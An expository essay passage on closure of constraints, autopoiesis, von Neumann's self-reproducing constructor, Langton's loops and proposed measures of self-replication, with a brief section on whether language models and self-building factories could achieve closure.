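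Constraints are closed when each one depends on others in the system for its production or upkeep and helps to produce or maintain others. Two constraints are enough, as in a hypothetical pool stocked with fragments of two kinds of molecule, A and B. A molecule of A holds two fragments of B together until they join, and a molecule of B does the same for fragments of A. Each joining takes about a second and leaves the helper molecule unchanged, so on that timescale A is a constraint on the production of B. Over several hours the A molecules fall apart, and new ones can form only with the help of B.

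Suppose each molecule lasts ten hours on average and in that time helps to make one molecule of the other kind. If there are a hundred of each, both populations will stay near a hundred. If we remove every B, the A molecules will help to make new ones, and both populations will settle at around fifty. If we remove both kinds, no molecules will be left to join the fragments together.

But closure alone does not guarantee survival. If each molecule helped to make only 0.9 replacements on average in its lifetime, both kinds would die out, even though each still made the other. Similarly, a team of repair robots has to do more repairs than its own robots need.

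Chemists have built sets of molecules that produce one another. Kauffman and Roli describe a set of nine peptides (short chains of amino acids) from Gonen Ashkenasy's laboratory, in which each peptide joins two fragments to form the next. The experimenters supply the fragments. Closure permits this because it requires the set to produce its own constraints, here the peptides, but not the material they act on.

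A data centre is a harder case because its parts protect each other, but mutual protection is not enough for closure. The computers control the cooling, and the cooling stops the computers from overheating. This slows the damage, but the computers and the cooling pumps will still wear out because neither makes the other.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the step "from a flame to a cell". *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) points out that autopoiesis, Rosen's loop and closure of constraints all take the form of a fixed point, something a process turns back into itself. The process must regenerate the components and their boundary in autopoiesis, the makers in Rosen's loop, and the constraints in closure of constraints.

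### Can a computer simulate such a system?

Rosen also claimed that no Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite list of rules and unlimited memory, could simulate a system closed to efficient causation. In outline, he argued that a program needs its functions specified before it can use them. In an (M,R)-system, *f* comes from Φ, Φ comes from β, β comes from *b*, and *b* comes from *f*, so whichever one a programmer specifies first depends on another that has not been specified yet.

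However, a computer can solve some circular definitions. For example, in *x* = *y*/2 + 1 and *y* = *x*/2 + 1, each number depends on the other. A program can set both to zero and apply the two rules repeatedly. It gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and can get as close as anyone likes to the answer, 2.

Critics have tried to do something similar for Rosen's loop. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that his central proof was invalid. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions, including themselves, as inputs. They concluded that the loop was computable. In 2013 Derek Gatherer and Vashti Galpin ran a computer model of an (M,R)-system and found that it reached stable states from some starting conditions, but they did not claim a formal proof of computability.

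Rubin, Roli and colleagues consider these refutations inconclusive in *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026). They cite Rosen's student Aloisius Louie, who held that several critics had replaced Rosen's definitions with looser ones. They also object that Mossio and his co-authors count computations that never finish. If every computation has to finish, they argue, deciding whether a system achieves closure runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

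This reply is weak for two reasons. First, a simulation of a continuing process does not have to finish. A program can follow the Moon's orbit for as long as it runs, calculating each position in a finite time. Second, rephrasing closure as a question about halting does not show that closure is undecidable, because easy questions can be rephrased the same way. For example, one can ask whether 91 is prime by asking whether a program that searches for its factors will stop. For a finite list of parts and makers, a computer can check whether every maker appears among the things made.

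Kauffman and Roli report that similar computer searches have found self-sustaining sets of small molecules in the metabolisms of all 6,700 bacteria and other simple cells examined, although nobody has yet shown that these sets reproduce in a test tube. Rubin and colleagues would reply that this kind of catalysis falls short of full organizational closure. They may be right, but a computer might still be able to find a stricter pattern, and their objection is a reason to search for one.

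They also cite protein folding, arguing that the program AlphaFold depends on databases of measured structures and still does not match laboratory results exactly. But the imperfections of one program are weak evidence of a limit on all possible programs.

Their main claim is narrower than Rosen's. They accept that computers can simulate living things in some respects, but deny that an algorithm can fully capture how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence. Part of this is hard to dispute. Even a perfect simulation of self-production would not bring the computer running it any closer to producing itself. For example, a computer that simulates a cell renewing its membrane every hour does not renew any of its own chips by doing so.

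### Patterns that maintain themselves on a grid

The 1974 paper contained an early simulation of this kind. Particles moved on a grid, and a catalyst joined them in pairs to form links. The links bonded into a chain that could close around the catalyst. Links sometimes decayed and left gaps, which new links from inside could fill. When Barry McMullin and Varela returned to the model in 1997, they found that the published description had left out a rule. Without it, spare links stuck to one another and could not reach the gaps. The model also never produced its own catalyst. Rubin and colleagues treat this as a failure of closure, though the generous reading of step 6 allows it.

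In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), Randall Beer looked for self-production in John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. Beer treated each application of this rule as a process whose result other processes then use. He showed that compact patterns which persist or keep recurring can be described as networks of interdependent processes, with each network constructing itself and maintaining its own boundary.

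The block, a two-by-two group of live squares, maintains itself because each square has the other three as live neighbours. The dead squares around it have at most two live neighbours each, so they stay dead. If one corner is turned off, it still has three live neighbours and comes back at the next step. But if a single extra square is turned on directly beside one of the block's sides, the whole pattern disappears in four steps. Another pattern, the glider, has five live squares and keeps its form while moving to different squares, reappearing every four steps one square further along a diagonal.

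Beer offered his analysis as a first step towards a formal theory. The analysis depends on treating a change in a square's state as the production of a component, since the squares themselves never appear or disappear. The original test allows this because a system that passes it is autopoietic only in "the space in which its components exist", so a block could count as autopoietic on the grid. Whitaker's guide reserves the word "living" for autopoietic systems in physical space. The computer that runs the game is in physical space, but it has made none of its own parts.

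### Factories that make all their own parts

A machine could meet the self-production criterion in physical space only by making physical parts. One candidate would be a group of mines, refineries, chip plants, power stations and robots that together make every component they use. No such system exists, but the criteria should determine whether it would qualify.

A technological system's material would not disqualify it from being autopoietic. According to the 1974 paper, different kinds of components could realize the same organization if they had the right properties. Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, concludes that present AI systems are not autopoietic because programmers build and maintain them from outside, but he sees no barrier in principle to an autopoietic artificial system.

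The factories would pass steps 5 and 6 if they also built their own walls and fences. Step 4 is harder to meet, because no single physical boundary encloses sites scattered across a continent. One answer is to define the system's boundary by production rather than location, so that a machine belongs to the system if the system makes it and it helps to make other parts of the system. It is doubtful whether this satisfies step 4, since the test was designed with a membrane in mind, but Rosen's loop and closure of constraints do not require a physical boundary.

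The factories would have a stronger claim to be autopoietic than human societies, which some theorists have also described that way. Whitaker reports that nobody has shown that societies meet the original criteria. A society consists of people, and it is hard to show that the society itself produces them. This problem would not arise for robots made in the system's own factories.

The factories could be closed in Rosen's sense and still depend on people. Bacteria in a laboratory make all their own enzymes, but they may live on a broth that technicians prepare every week. A factory system could likewise make all its own machines from steel and silicon that people refine. The steel and silicon would be material causes, so the loop of makers would be closed, but the system would stop when deliveries stopped. A system that imported one kind of bearing would fail Rosen's test, however little the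 bearings mattered. Engineers therefore also measure closure by mass and by number of parts.

Another objection is that artefacts always serve ends set from outside. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) that a machine works for its maker or user, while an organism works to keep itself going. Rubin and colleagues observe that the designers of artificial autonomous systems introduce their own constraints and standards. Even if the factories made all their parts, they might still be doing so to serve an engineer's purpose.

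An outside purpose can coexist with self-production. Brewer's yeast serves the brewer, who may have bred the strain for that purpose, but it produces itself just as wild yeast does. The origin of the purpose should not matter, because autopoiesis concerns how a system works now, whatever its history. If chemists assembled a bacterium from bottled ingredients, and it went on to grow and renew its parts, it would meet the same criterion as natural bacteria.

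Supporters of the objection could answer that yeast has an end of its own as well as the brewer's, while the factories would have only the engineer's. Whether this is right depends on where ends come from. Stafford Beer, in his preface, took purpose to be something an observer brings in, so on his view yeast has no more purpose of its own than a factory does. *Life as Plasmas* grounds purpose in closure, because the parts exist through the whole that they sustain. On that view, factories that achieved closure would acquire ends of their own in the same way as a cell. Neither view supports permanently excluding artefacts. The objection does apply to a system that would stop unless its operators kept supplying its goals, because such a system depends on human decisions as well as being artificial.

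### Language models and closure

Rubin and colleagues apply their account to large language models, AI systems trained on text. They acknowledge that recent versions do more than turn an input into an output. A model can adapt to earlier parts of a conversation without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It can also use software tools, respond to the results, and store information for later sessions. Training with human feedback also gives it stable tendencies that may look like goals.

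The paper concludes that these systems are engineered approximations of closure. Information circulates in a loop, but the loop does not regenerate what it depends on, including objectives, training procedures, computing equipment and energy. This is a conceptual analysis without experiments, so the conclusion depends on whether closure requires regenerating those things.

Taking in energy from outside should not count against a system's self-production, since every cell does that too, but relying on equipment it does not produce should. A language model's weights and chips constrain how it turns one text into another, and in ordinary use the text it produces does not make either. If a model writes notes to itself and later revises them, its notes and its behaviour do affect each other, but the model does nothing to replace the chips this process runs on.

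This part of the argument concerns models as people run them now. If an AI system directed factories that made its chips, its output would help produce the equipment it ran on, so the complaint about equipment would no longer hold for the AI and its factories taken together. The complaint about objectives would remain, but it would then have the same problem as the general objection to artefacts, since brewer's yeast also serves objectives that somebody else chose.

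## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds itself

A cell can make its own parts and even another cell, but manufacturing machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it cuts bolts. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from September 1948, von Neumann explained why this looks like a general rule. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it, plus the equipment to read and carry out the plan. It would then always contain more than the machine it builds, and each generation would be simpler than the last. But organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods some of their descendants have become more complicated.

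The copy also needs a plan if it is to reproduce in turn, so the plan apparently must contain a plan of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann later met this problem when he designed a machine on a grid of squares. His notation used one number for each square, six more for the machine's size and position, and a punctuation mark after every number. A plan for a machine of 10,000 squares therefore took up at least 20,012 squares and could not fit inside the machine it described.

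### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts. In lectures in June 1948 he described eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a "muscle" that could contract, a device for joining parts and a device for cutting them apart. The choice of parts matters because if every part could already do what a living organism does, there would be nothing left to explain, but a designer who started from single atoms would get stuck on problems of chemistry.

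These parts can also store a description. In a long chain of girders, for example, a side girder at a joint can stand for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Let d(*X*) be a chain that describes a machine *X*. The design has three working units:

- The constructor, *A*, reads d(*X*), collects the parts it needs and builds *X*.
- The copier, *B*, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, *C*, switches the other two on in the right order, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.

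Von Neumann took the idea of the constructor from Alan Turing, who had shown that one computing machine can imitate any other when given a description of it. Von Neumann's constructor instead builds the machine described.

None of the three units can reproduce by itself. But *X* can be any machine, including *A* + *B* + *C*. The table shows what happens when the three units receive their own description.

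| Step | Machines | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| *B* turns the description into three copies | 1 | 3 |
| *A* builds a second *A* + *B* + *C*, using up one copy | 2 | 2 |
| *C* attaches one copy to each machine and separates them | 2 | 2 |

In von Neumann's 1949 version, *B* made only two copies of the description. The constructor used up one and the offspring took the other, so the parent had none left and could not reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that a third copy solves this. In the 1948 version, the constructor built before the copier ran, which makes no difference to the logic.

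The designer can specify *A*, *B* and *C* completely before choosing what they will build. The designer needs to write out d(*A* + *B* + *C*) only after that, and adding this description to the machine does not change *A*, *B* or *C*. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though the machine receives a description of itself.

### Reading the description and copying it

The endless plan disappears because the description covers only the machinery. It does not have to describe itself, since the copier duplicates it as it stands. The same trick works in a program that prints its own text, such as this one in the language Python:

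```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

The first line stores the text between the single quotation marks under the name `a`. The second line contains two commands. The first command prints "a =" and then the stored text with its quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The second command prints the stored text without the quotation marks, which reproduces the second line.

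The stored text serves as the description. The program prints it once in quotation marks, as copied data, and once without them, as a new set of commands. Printing only the quoted version would produce a description with no commands to act on it, and printing only the unquoted version would produce commands that refer to a missing description. The paper *Automaton introspection* cites 1963 work by Lee and by Thatcher on Turing machines that print or describe themselves in a similar way.

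Living cells also use their DNA in two ways, copying it when they divide and reading it between divisions to make proteins. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, point out that von Neumann proposed his model five years before James Watson and Francis Crick identified the double helix. Von Neumann thought that genes probably contained only general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

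### What the offspring inherit

Suppose the second line of the Python program ends with the comment "# red", and so does the stored text in the first line, just before the closing quotation mark. Python ignores comments, so the program still prints itself. If somebody changes "red" to "blue" only in the second line, the program prints "red" in both lines and the change is lost. If they change it only in the stored text, the next program has "blue" in both lines, and so do all its descendants.

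Von Neumann's machine can carry an extra device, *D*, which does some other job, such as welding. If the description covers *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, the offspring will also have the device. The effect of a random change depends on where it occurs.

| What changes | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The parent's own *D* | The offspring has a normal *D* |
| The parent's own *A*, *B* or *C* | Reproduction fails |
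| The description of *D* | The offspring has an altered *D* and passes it on |
| The description of *A*, *B* or *C* | The offspring is sterile |

A machine built from a description therefore does not inherit some kinds of its parent's wear. A parent with a bent welding arm has offspring with straight arms, as long as its constructor still works. But errors in the description build up. Suppose a description has 145,000 symbols and the copier gets one symbol in a million wrong. About 13 per cent of copies will contain an error, and after ten generations only about 23 per cent of lines of descent will still have the original description. A population can survive this if the faulty machines die out, but a factory with only one successor would need to check its copies.

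McMullin and colleagues dispute the last row of the table. They accept that a change in the description of the constructor will usually produce sterile offspring, but argue that it won't always. They tested this in Tierra, a system created by the ecologist Tom Ray in which small programs reproduce in a shared computer memory. Their starting program used a lookup table to translate its description into working code, and the description included the table itself. A mutation could therefore change how the offspring translated its own description.

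Some programs with altered tables went on to breed true. To find out how much the translation had changed, the experimenters put the description of a distant descendant into the original program, which could not rebuild the descendant from it. Such changes therefore do not always cause sterility. Some could be harmless, for instance if they affect a code word that the description never uses. But the experiment used a very simple code, and McMullin and colleagues did not expect the changes they found to make much difference to what could evolve.

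### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could make machines at least as complex as themselves. By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, but he had no exact measure of this and was willing to use the number of parts as a crude substitute. In 1949 he guessed that the threshold for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would be in the millions of parts, though he said he did not have a good estimate.

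His design is an argument that machines above the threshold can exist, but it does not show where the threshold is. He said of his later work on the grid that he could not prove that his constructions were the best possible or that his assumptions were the weakest. Nor did he prove that every simpler machine must lose complexity when it builds another. Christopher Langton's loops of 1984, for example, are patterns of only 86 cells that produce more loops like themselves, though they cannot build anything else. Von Neumann would have wanted more than this, because he thought that growing crystals reproduced themselves only in a naive sense. He suggested excluding them by requiring that a self-reproducing system can also pass on changes.

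A machine of von Neumann's design can build offspring more complicated than itself. If *A* + *B* + *C* starts with a description of *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, its offspring will have a device, *D*, that the parent lacked. In this case, though, a designer has already put the plan of *D* into the description. For complexity to grow without a designer, the description itself has to change so that it specifies something new and useful.

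The design makes this possible because the constructor can build whatever the description specifies. Random changes could repeatedly lengthen the description of *D* without affecting *A*, *B* and *C*. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, thought von Neumann's main insight into evolution was that organisms can become more complex by extending their genetic instructions, without needing to change their basic biochemistry.

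The fact that machines could evolve in this way doesn't make it likely, because every step would have to produce a machine that survives and competes well enough to reproduce. Von Neumann listed the evolution of more complicated and efficient machines as a separate question and made only a few remarks about it, partly because nobody had defined efficiency. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of later work, rightly refers to his "solutions or partial solutions". His detailed machine would also have been poorly suited to evolution because it was so easily damaged.

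### The machine on a grid

Floating girders and muscles are hard to treat mathematically. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann use a grid instead. The result was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule and change state together in steps. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann presented this design in public at Princeton in March 1953.

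1. One state is blank. A machine is a pattern of other states on a blank background.
2. Sixteen states act as wires. They carry signals up, down, left or right, and come in two varieties, each of which can erase wires of the other variety.
3. Four states act as junctions, which can combine signals, delay them or split them.
4. The remaining eight are intermediate states in construction. When signals reach a blank cell, it passes through some of these states and ends up as a wire or a junction, depending on the sequence of signals.

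To build something, the machine extends an arm of wires into an empty area and sends signals along it to set one cell at a time. Everything it builds must stay inactive until construction is finished, because a half-finished machine that started to run could damage itself. The arm then sends the completed machine a signal to start. The description lies in a row of cells beside the constructor. To read a cell, the machine runs a loop of wire through it, sends signals around the loop, and checks how they have changed when they return.

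Von Neumann died in 1957 before finishing the design. Burks completed it and published it in 1966. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits James Thatcher with filling in and simplifying parts of the constructor. A popular article of 1955 gave the combined size of the machine and its description as about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time.

In 1968 the British computer scientist Edgar Codd produced a version with only eight states per cell. Pesavento observes that this made the constructor more complex. When Tim Hutton built Codd's machine in 2009, correcting some small errors, it took up 283,126,588 cells. The small number of states only partly explains this size, since John Devore, who adjusted Codd's rules in 1973 but kept the eight states, needed just 94,794 cells.

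Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili built the first working version of von Neumann's machine in 1995, adding three states to make the design more compact. Nobili, William Buckley and Adam Goucher later built others.

| Version | States per cell | Cells in the machine | Cells in the description | Steps to make one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
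| Nobili, 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 9.6 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

At a thousand steps a second, the 1995 machine would have taken two years to copy itself, and its designers published it before they had seen it finish. Faster simulation methods have since cut the time to minutes. Most of the improvement in the machines themselves came from shorter descriptions. Between 1995 and 2012, the machinery shrank by a little over a third, while the description shrank to a sixteenth of its length, mainly because the designers found more compact codes.

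Buckley pointed out that the 1995 version could make only one copy, because it did not return to its original condition after reproducing. Each copy could then make one of its own, but at most one machine could reproduce at any time, and the population would die out if that machine were lost.

### Free parts and an empty world

A blank cell on the grid turns into a wire whenever the right signals arrive. This takes no energy, mining or refining, and the wire never wears out. The floating machine has similar advantages, since the parts it needs drift past ready-made. Critics can fairly say that the design leaves out most of what makes a self-reproducing factory hard to build.

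Von Neumann agreed with much of this. In 1949 he said that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown away half the problem, perhaps the more important half. He wanted to find out how parts must be organised for a machine to reproduce, and he could do that without explaining where they came from. He planned to deal with energy later, possibly by adding a battery to the list of parts. He also intended to follow the grid with more lifelike models, in which time ran continuously or parts behaved unpredictably, but he had worked out only the grid in detail when he died.

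That defence is sound, because von Neumann showed that self-reproduction is logically possible. If it were not, no supply of parts or energy would have helped.

The grid also has to be empty. If two machines grow into each other, their signals can interfere in ways that neither design allows for. A machine's earlier offspring can also obstruct it, so von Neumann had the machine build each one at a different site. He had no comparable solution for unrelated machines, though he noted that such conflicts might drive natural selection.

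### Copying by self-inspection

Von Neumann gave practical reasons for having a machine work from a stored description instead of examining itself. Examining an active machine may disturb it, so the machine could change while it was being copied. It is also hard to see every part of a solid object without taking it apart, whereas a reading device can move along a description stored as a chain and miss nothing.

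He also suspected that self-inspection might lead to logical contradictions like Richard's paradox, which arises when a definition refers to a complete list of definitions that ought to include it. But a computer program can read and print its own file without contradiction. A machine runs into a contradiction of that kind if it has to predict everything it will do and then do something else, but not if it only has to list its parts.

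In the 1970s Richard Laing designed abstract machines that reproduce by self-inspection. One part of the machine can stay inactive while another reads it, which avoids the disturbance that worried von Neumann. The machine can then build a copy from this description. Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai later designed patterns on a grid that generate a code from their own shape and reproduce from it.

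Self-inspection could save a lot of space, since the stored description took up 96 per cent of the cells in the 1995 machine. But the offspring would inherit any change to the parent, including damage such as a bent arm as well as useful modifications. Successive generations would deteriorate as they copied this wear, unless the machines could tell damage from design. A stored description provides a standard for what the machine should be like.

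Direct copying and reproduction from a description are not always easy to tell apart. McMullin and colleagues say that ordinary Tierra programs reproduce by direct copying, which works because the contents of computer memory stay still and a program can read any location. Taylor had argued earlier, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, that the same programs reproduce from a description, though he admitted that the distinction was blurred. Both views make sense, because a program's text is a description when the program copies it and part of the machine when the computer runs it.

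### Whether cells work this way

Kauffman and Roli deny that a living cell is one of von Neumann's machines. His constructor can build anything and needs instructions to build something in particular, but they argue that a cell builds specifically itself. They also point to the set of nine peptides that make one another without separate instructions. The peptides are both the machinery and its product, so the distinction between hardware and software does not apply.

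Kauffman and Roli report a partial reply from the physicist Paul Davies, who argues that genes and the equipment that reads them amount to a universal constructor for proteins, because the equipment will make any protein that a gene encodes. They accept this for proteins but not for the whole cell. If somebody replaced all of a cell's genes with random DNA, the cell would make the corresponding proteins and almost certainly die.

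That test is harsh, because a random description would not produce a working machine in von Neumann's design either. A more informative test is to give the cell a sensible description of something else. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome based on one species of bacterium into a cell of a related species. The resulting colonies had the characteristics of the species that the genome came from. The recipient cell had therefore used the foreign description and, over several generations, turned into what it described. The cell is a constructor with a limited range, however, since this worked between close relatives and nobody has made a bacterium build something as different as an oak.

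The peptides show that a system can reproduce its parts without a separate description, but such a system may not have many heritable variations. McMullin and colleagues use a distinction from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry between limited heredity, in which only a few variants can be passed on reliably, and unlimited heredity, in which an indefinitely large number can. DNA and von Neumann's chain of girders both allow unlimited heredity, because any sequence of symbols can be copied as easily as any other.

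### How much a constructor must be able to build

A machine can build copies of itself without being able to build everything else. Freitas and Merkle quote a passage that describes universality as "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. If a constructor could build only itself, a copier, a controller and one kind of pump, it could still be part of a machine that reproduced. Langton's loops also reproduce without universality, and with far less machinery.

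Even a universal constructor might not be able to build itself. It could be called universal because it can build every machine in some large class, without belonging to that class itself. Von Neumann's constructor can build any pattern that stays inactive until it receives a starting signal, so he had to make sure that his own machine could start out inactive too. According to the same passage, he got round this difficulty without drawing attention to it. Similarly, a factory that could make every kind of machine under ten tonnes might be unable to copy itself if it needed a twenty-tonne press.

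Von Neumann asked for a more general constructor than self-reproduction requires because he wanted machines that could also do other work and whose descendants could do harder work. A constructor that could build only a few products would limit both. A factory that only has to replace itself can make far fewer products, but they must include every machine in the factory.

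## Telling self-reproduction from being copied

Von Neumann's machine makes its own copies, whereas a page needs a photocopier to copy it. A useful definition of self-reproduction should include the machine and exclude the page, but several proposed definitions do only one of these.

### Five things that multiply

A grid of squares starts with one square on and the rest off. At each step, a square comes on if any of its eight neighbours is on, and no square ever goes off. There are 9 "on" squares after one step, 25 after two, and (2*t* + 1)² after *t* steps. The number grows without limit, but an "on" square contributes only by being there when the rule switches on its neighbours.

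According to Wolfram's *Self-reproduction*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin noticed a rule around 1961 that copies patterns. In one version, a square is on at the next step if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are on now. A single "on" square therefore turns on its four neighbours and goes off. One step later, squares that touch an even number of these neighbours are off, so the only squares on are the four that lie two squares from the start in each direction. After four steps, there are again four "on" squares, now four squares from the start, and the same happens each time the number of steps doubles. In a larger pattern, each square spreads as if the others were absent, so the rule copies the whole pattern. A drawing ten squares wide becomes four separate copies after 16 steps, 16 copies after 144 steps and 64 copies after 1,168.

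A page in a photocopier is being copied, not reproducing itself, since the photocopier would copy a blank sheet just as readily. A salt crystal grows in a supersaturated solution, and if it breaks, both pieces keep growing. A computer virus is harder to classify because, unlike the page, it contains instructions for copying itself.

### Ashby on the machine and its environment

In *The self-reproducing system* (1962), a chapter in a volume edited by Charles Muses, Ashby argued that reproduction is a property of a machine and its environment together. For example, rabbits could not reproduce on the Moon, and a meadow produces no young rabbits unless it already has rabbits in it. Like his argument against self-organization, this claim is true of everything, so it cannot by itself distinguish a rabbit from a photocopied page.

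One possible test is to keep the environment the same and change the object. A photocopier copies any page, and Fredkin's rule copies any pattern. But two rabbits in a meadow can become twenty, while stones in the same meadow do not multiply, so the rabbits must contribute something that stones lack.

But an environment can be selective about what it copies and still do all the copying. Suppose a photocopier copies only pages that carry a particular 40-bit barcode. Only about one random barcode in a trillion would start the copier, but a page with the right barcode is as passive as any other page.

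### Langton's demand that the object direct its own copying

Burks proposed that a self-reproducing automaton must also be a Turing machine, a minimum of complexity meant to exclude trivial cases. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) quotes Langton's objection that this would also exclude every natural organism, since nobody had shown one to be equivalent to a Turing machine.

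Langton proposed in 1984 that a self-reproducing object should direct the construction of its own copy. It may rely on the rule of the grid, as every pattern must, but the rule must not simply copy it. He designed an 86-cell loop to meet this demand, and Sipper describes its main parts in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*.

1. Signals circulate in a closed channel with a wall on either side. An arm sticks out from the loop.
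2. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop and the other travels down the arm.
3. At the tip of the arm, the signals act as instructions. Some make the arm longer and others make it turn.
4. The same signals come round again and again, so the arm grows one side after another until it meets itself and closes.
5. The new loop separates from the old one with its own set of signals inside, and can start again.

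The whole process takes 151 steps. As in von Neumann's design, the loop uses its instructions twice, copying them at the junction and carrying them out at the tip. Under Fredkin's rule, by contrast, no part of the drawing acts as an instruction.

Langton's criterion is weak because "directing" is a matter of degree. Sipper reports that John Byl later made a loop of 12 cells, and that James Reggia and colleagues made one of five cells, each with six possible states. Five such cells have 7,776 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 13 bits. The 86 cells of Langton's loop, with eight states each, can hold up to 258 bits. As loops shrink, the rule must contain more of the information needed for copying, and Langton didn't say how much it can contain before a loop no longer counts as directing its own reproduction.

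### How much difference one copy makes

Sipper distinguishes replication, which yields an exact duplicate, from reproduction, in which mutation and the mixing of genes produce variety and eventually evolution. He acknowledges that most researchers use the two words interchangeably. The distinction concerns how alike the copies are, so it does not help identify what makes them. A photocopier can produce perfect or smudged pages, and the original is passive in both cases.

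Adams and Lipson treat exact replication as a limit that physical things approach but never quite reach. They also give up the search for a line between self-replication and other kinds of copying, and instead measure how much difference it makes to start with one example of a thing. Their score is

self-replicability = ln (amount of the thing over time if one is present at the start ÷ amount over the same time if none is).

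The two starting situations should otherwise be as similar as possible. A score of zero means the first example made no difference, and a negative score means it did harm.

One of their models is a crystal that grows exponentially. If a solution without a seed crystal has a 10 per cent chance of forming one in each unit of time, a seeded solution will eventually contain about 10.5 times as much crystal, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.35. If the chance is one in a thousand, the ratio is about a thousand and the score is 6.9. If a seed is almost certain to form at once, the score is close to zero.

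The score also works where things produce one another indirectly. In another of their examples, robots of type A can build only type B, but they can also convert a B into a C, and a C can convert another B into an A. One A therefore leads to more As, even though no robot builds its own type.

A score can be interpreted only alongside the comparison used to calculate it. Adams and Lipson calculate one for a ring of seven cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, counting how often three neighbouring cells are on together. Over fourteen steps, such a group appears 13 times when the ring starts with one and 7 times when it starts in a nearly identical state without one, so the score is ln (13/7), or 0.62. A ring that starts completely off alternates between all off and all on, and contains the group 49 times. Compared with that ring, the score would be ln (13/49), or −1.33.

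The score also does not depend on what does the copying. A page of text in an automatic photocopier would score very high, because the same text would almost never appear without the original page. Adams and Lipson raise a similar worry about a factory that copies anything placed in it, and hope that trivial cases will have low scores. Their evidence is a model of light pulses in a ring of optical fibre, where simple patterns tend to appear anyway, which is not true of a page of text. The score is a reasonable measure of whether something will spread once it exists, but it cannot show that the thing reproduces itself.

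### Machines that assemble copies from finished parts

In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose built blocks that could link up on a shaken track. Each block had latches and a piece that could tilt left or right. Two upright blocks bounced off each other, but a linked pair with the same tilt could catch an upright block and tilt it to match. When a fourth block joined, the chain split into two pairs. Penrose designed the blocks so that a pair could form only if one already existed.

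Adams and Lipson simulated a less perfect version, in which upright blocks had a 1 per cent chance of linking by themselves at each collision. With 400 blocks and a starting pair at the end where the collisions began, all the blocks ended up with that pair's tilt. Without a starting pair, half did on average, so the pair at most doubled the number of blocks with its tilt, giving a score of ln 2, or 0.69. Penrose supplied every block ready-made, and the shaking brought them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* mentions a related 1958 model that Homer Jacobson made from train sets and electronic circuits.

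In 2005 Victor Zykov, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University reported a more active machine, a stack of four motorized cubes that built another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. Each cube was 10 centimetres wide and could swivel along a diagonal and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. According to The Engineer, a British magazine, the stack bent over, set its top cube on the table, then picked up more cubes and added them to it. A stack could not reach over another of the same height, so the new robot had to help complete itself.

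The cubes arrived at fixed places with their motors, magnets, computers and programs already inside, and the table supplied electricity. People put out more cubes as the robot used them up. Adams and Lipson's score is the same whether a person or an automatic dispenser supplies the cubes. The difference matters for a test of human upkeep, though a dispenser that people have to fill would only delay the need for them.

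A robot can do more of the assembly itself and still depend on complicated parts. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembled six subsystems into a working replica of itself. Its surroundings were "partially structured", meaning their layout made some of the task easier.

In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported reproduction by xenobots, small living machines made from frog cells. They put twelve balls of about 3,000 cells each in a dish with some 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and within five days some piles had developed into swimming balls. These could repeat the process, but it stopped after at most two generations. The researchers used a computer search to find a better parent shape, a C that gathered more cells and extended the process to as many as four generations. The offspring were balls again,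 so they did not inherit the shape.

The experiment showed that moving objects can reproduce by gathering material, without growing or dividing. But the material was loose living cells with complete genomes, which stuck together and developed by themselves. The parents' contribution was to gather the cells, and the researchers had to supply fresh ones for every generation.

### The degree of self-replication

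Assembling a robot from four finished cubes is much easier than making one from metal and sand. Kiju Lee, Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian proposed in 2008 to measure this difference. In the simple version that Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, gives,

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a part that it receives.

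If the parts differ, he recommends using the most complex one. Complexity can mean the number of simple pieces in an object, the number of steps or the amount of energy needed to make it, or the length of the program that controls its manufacture.

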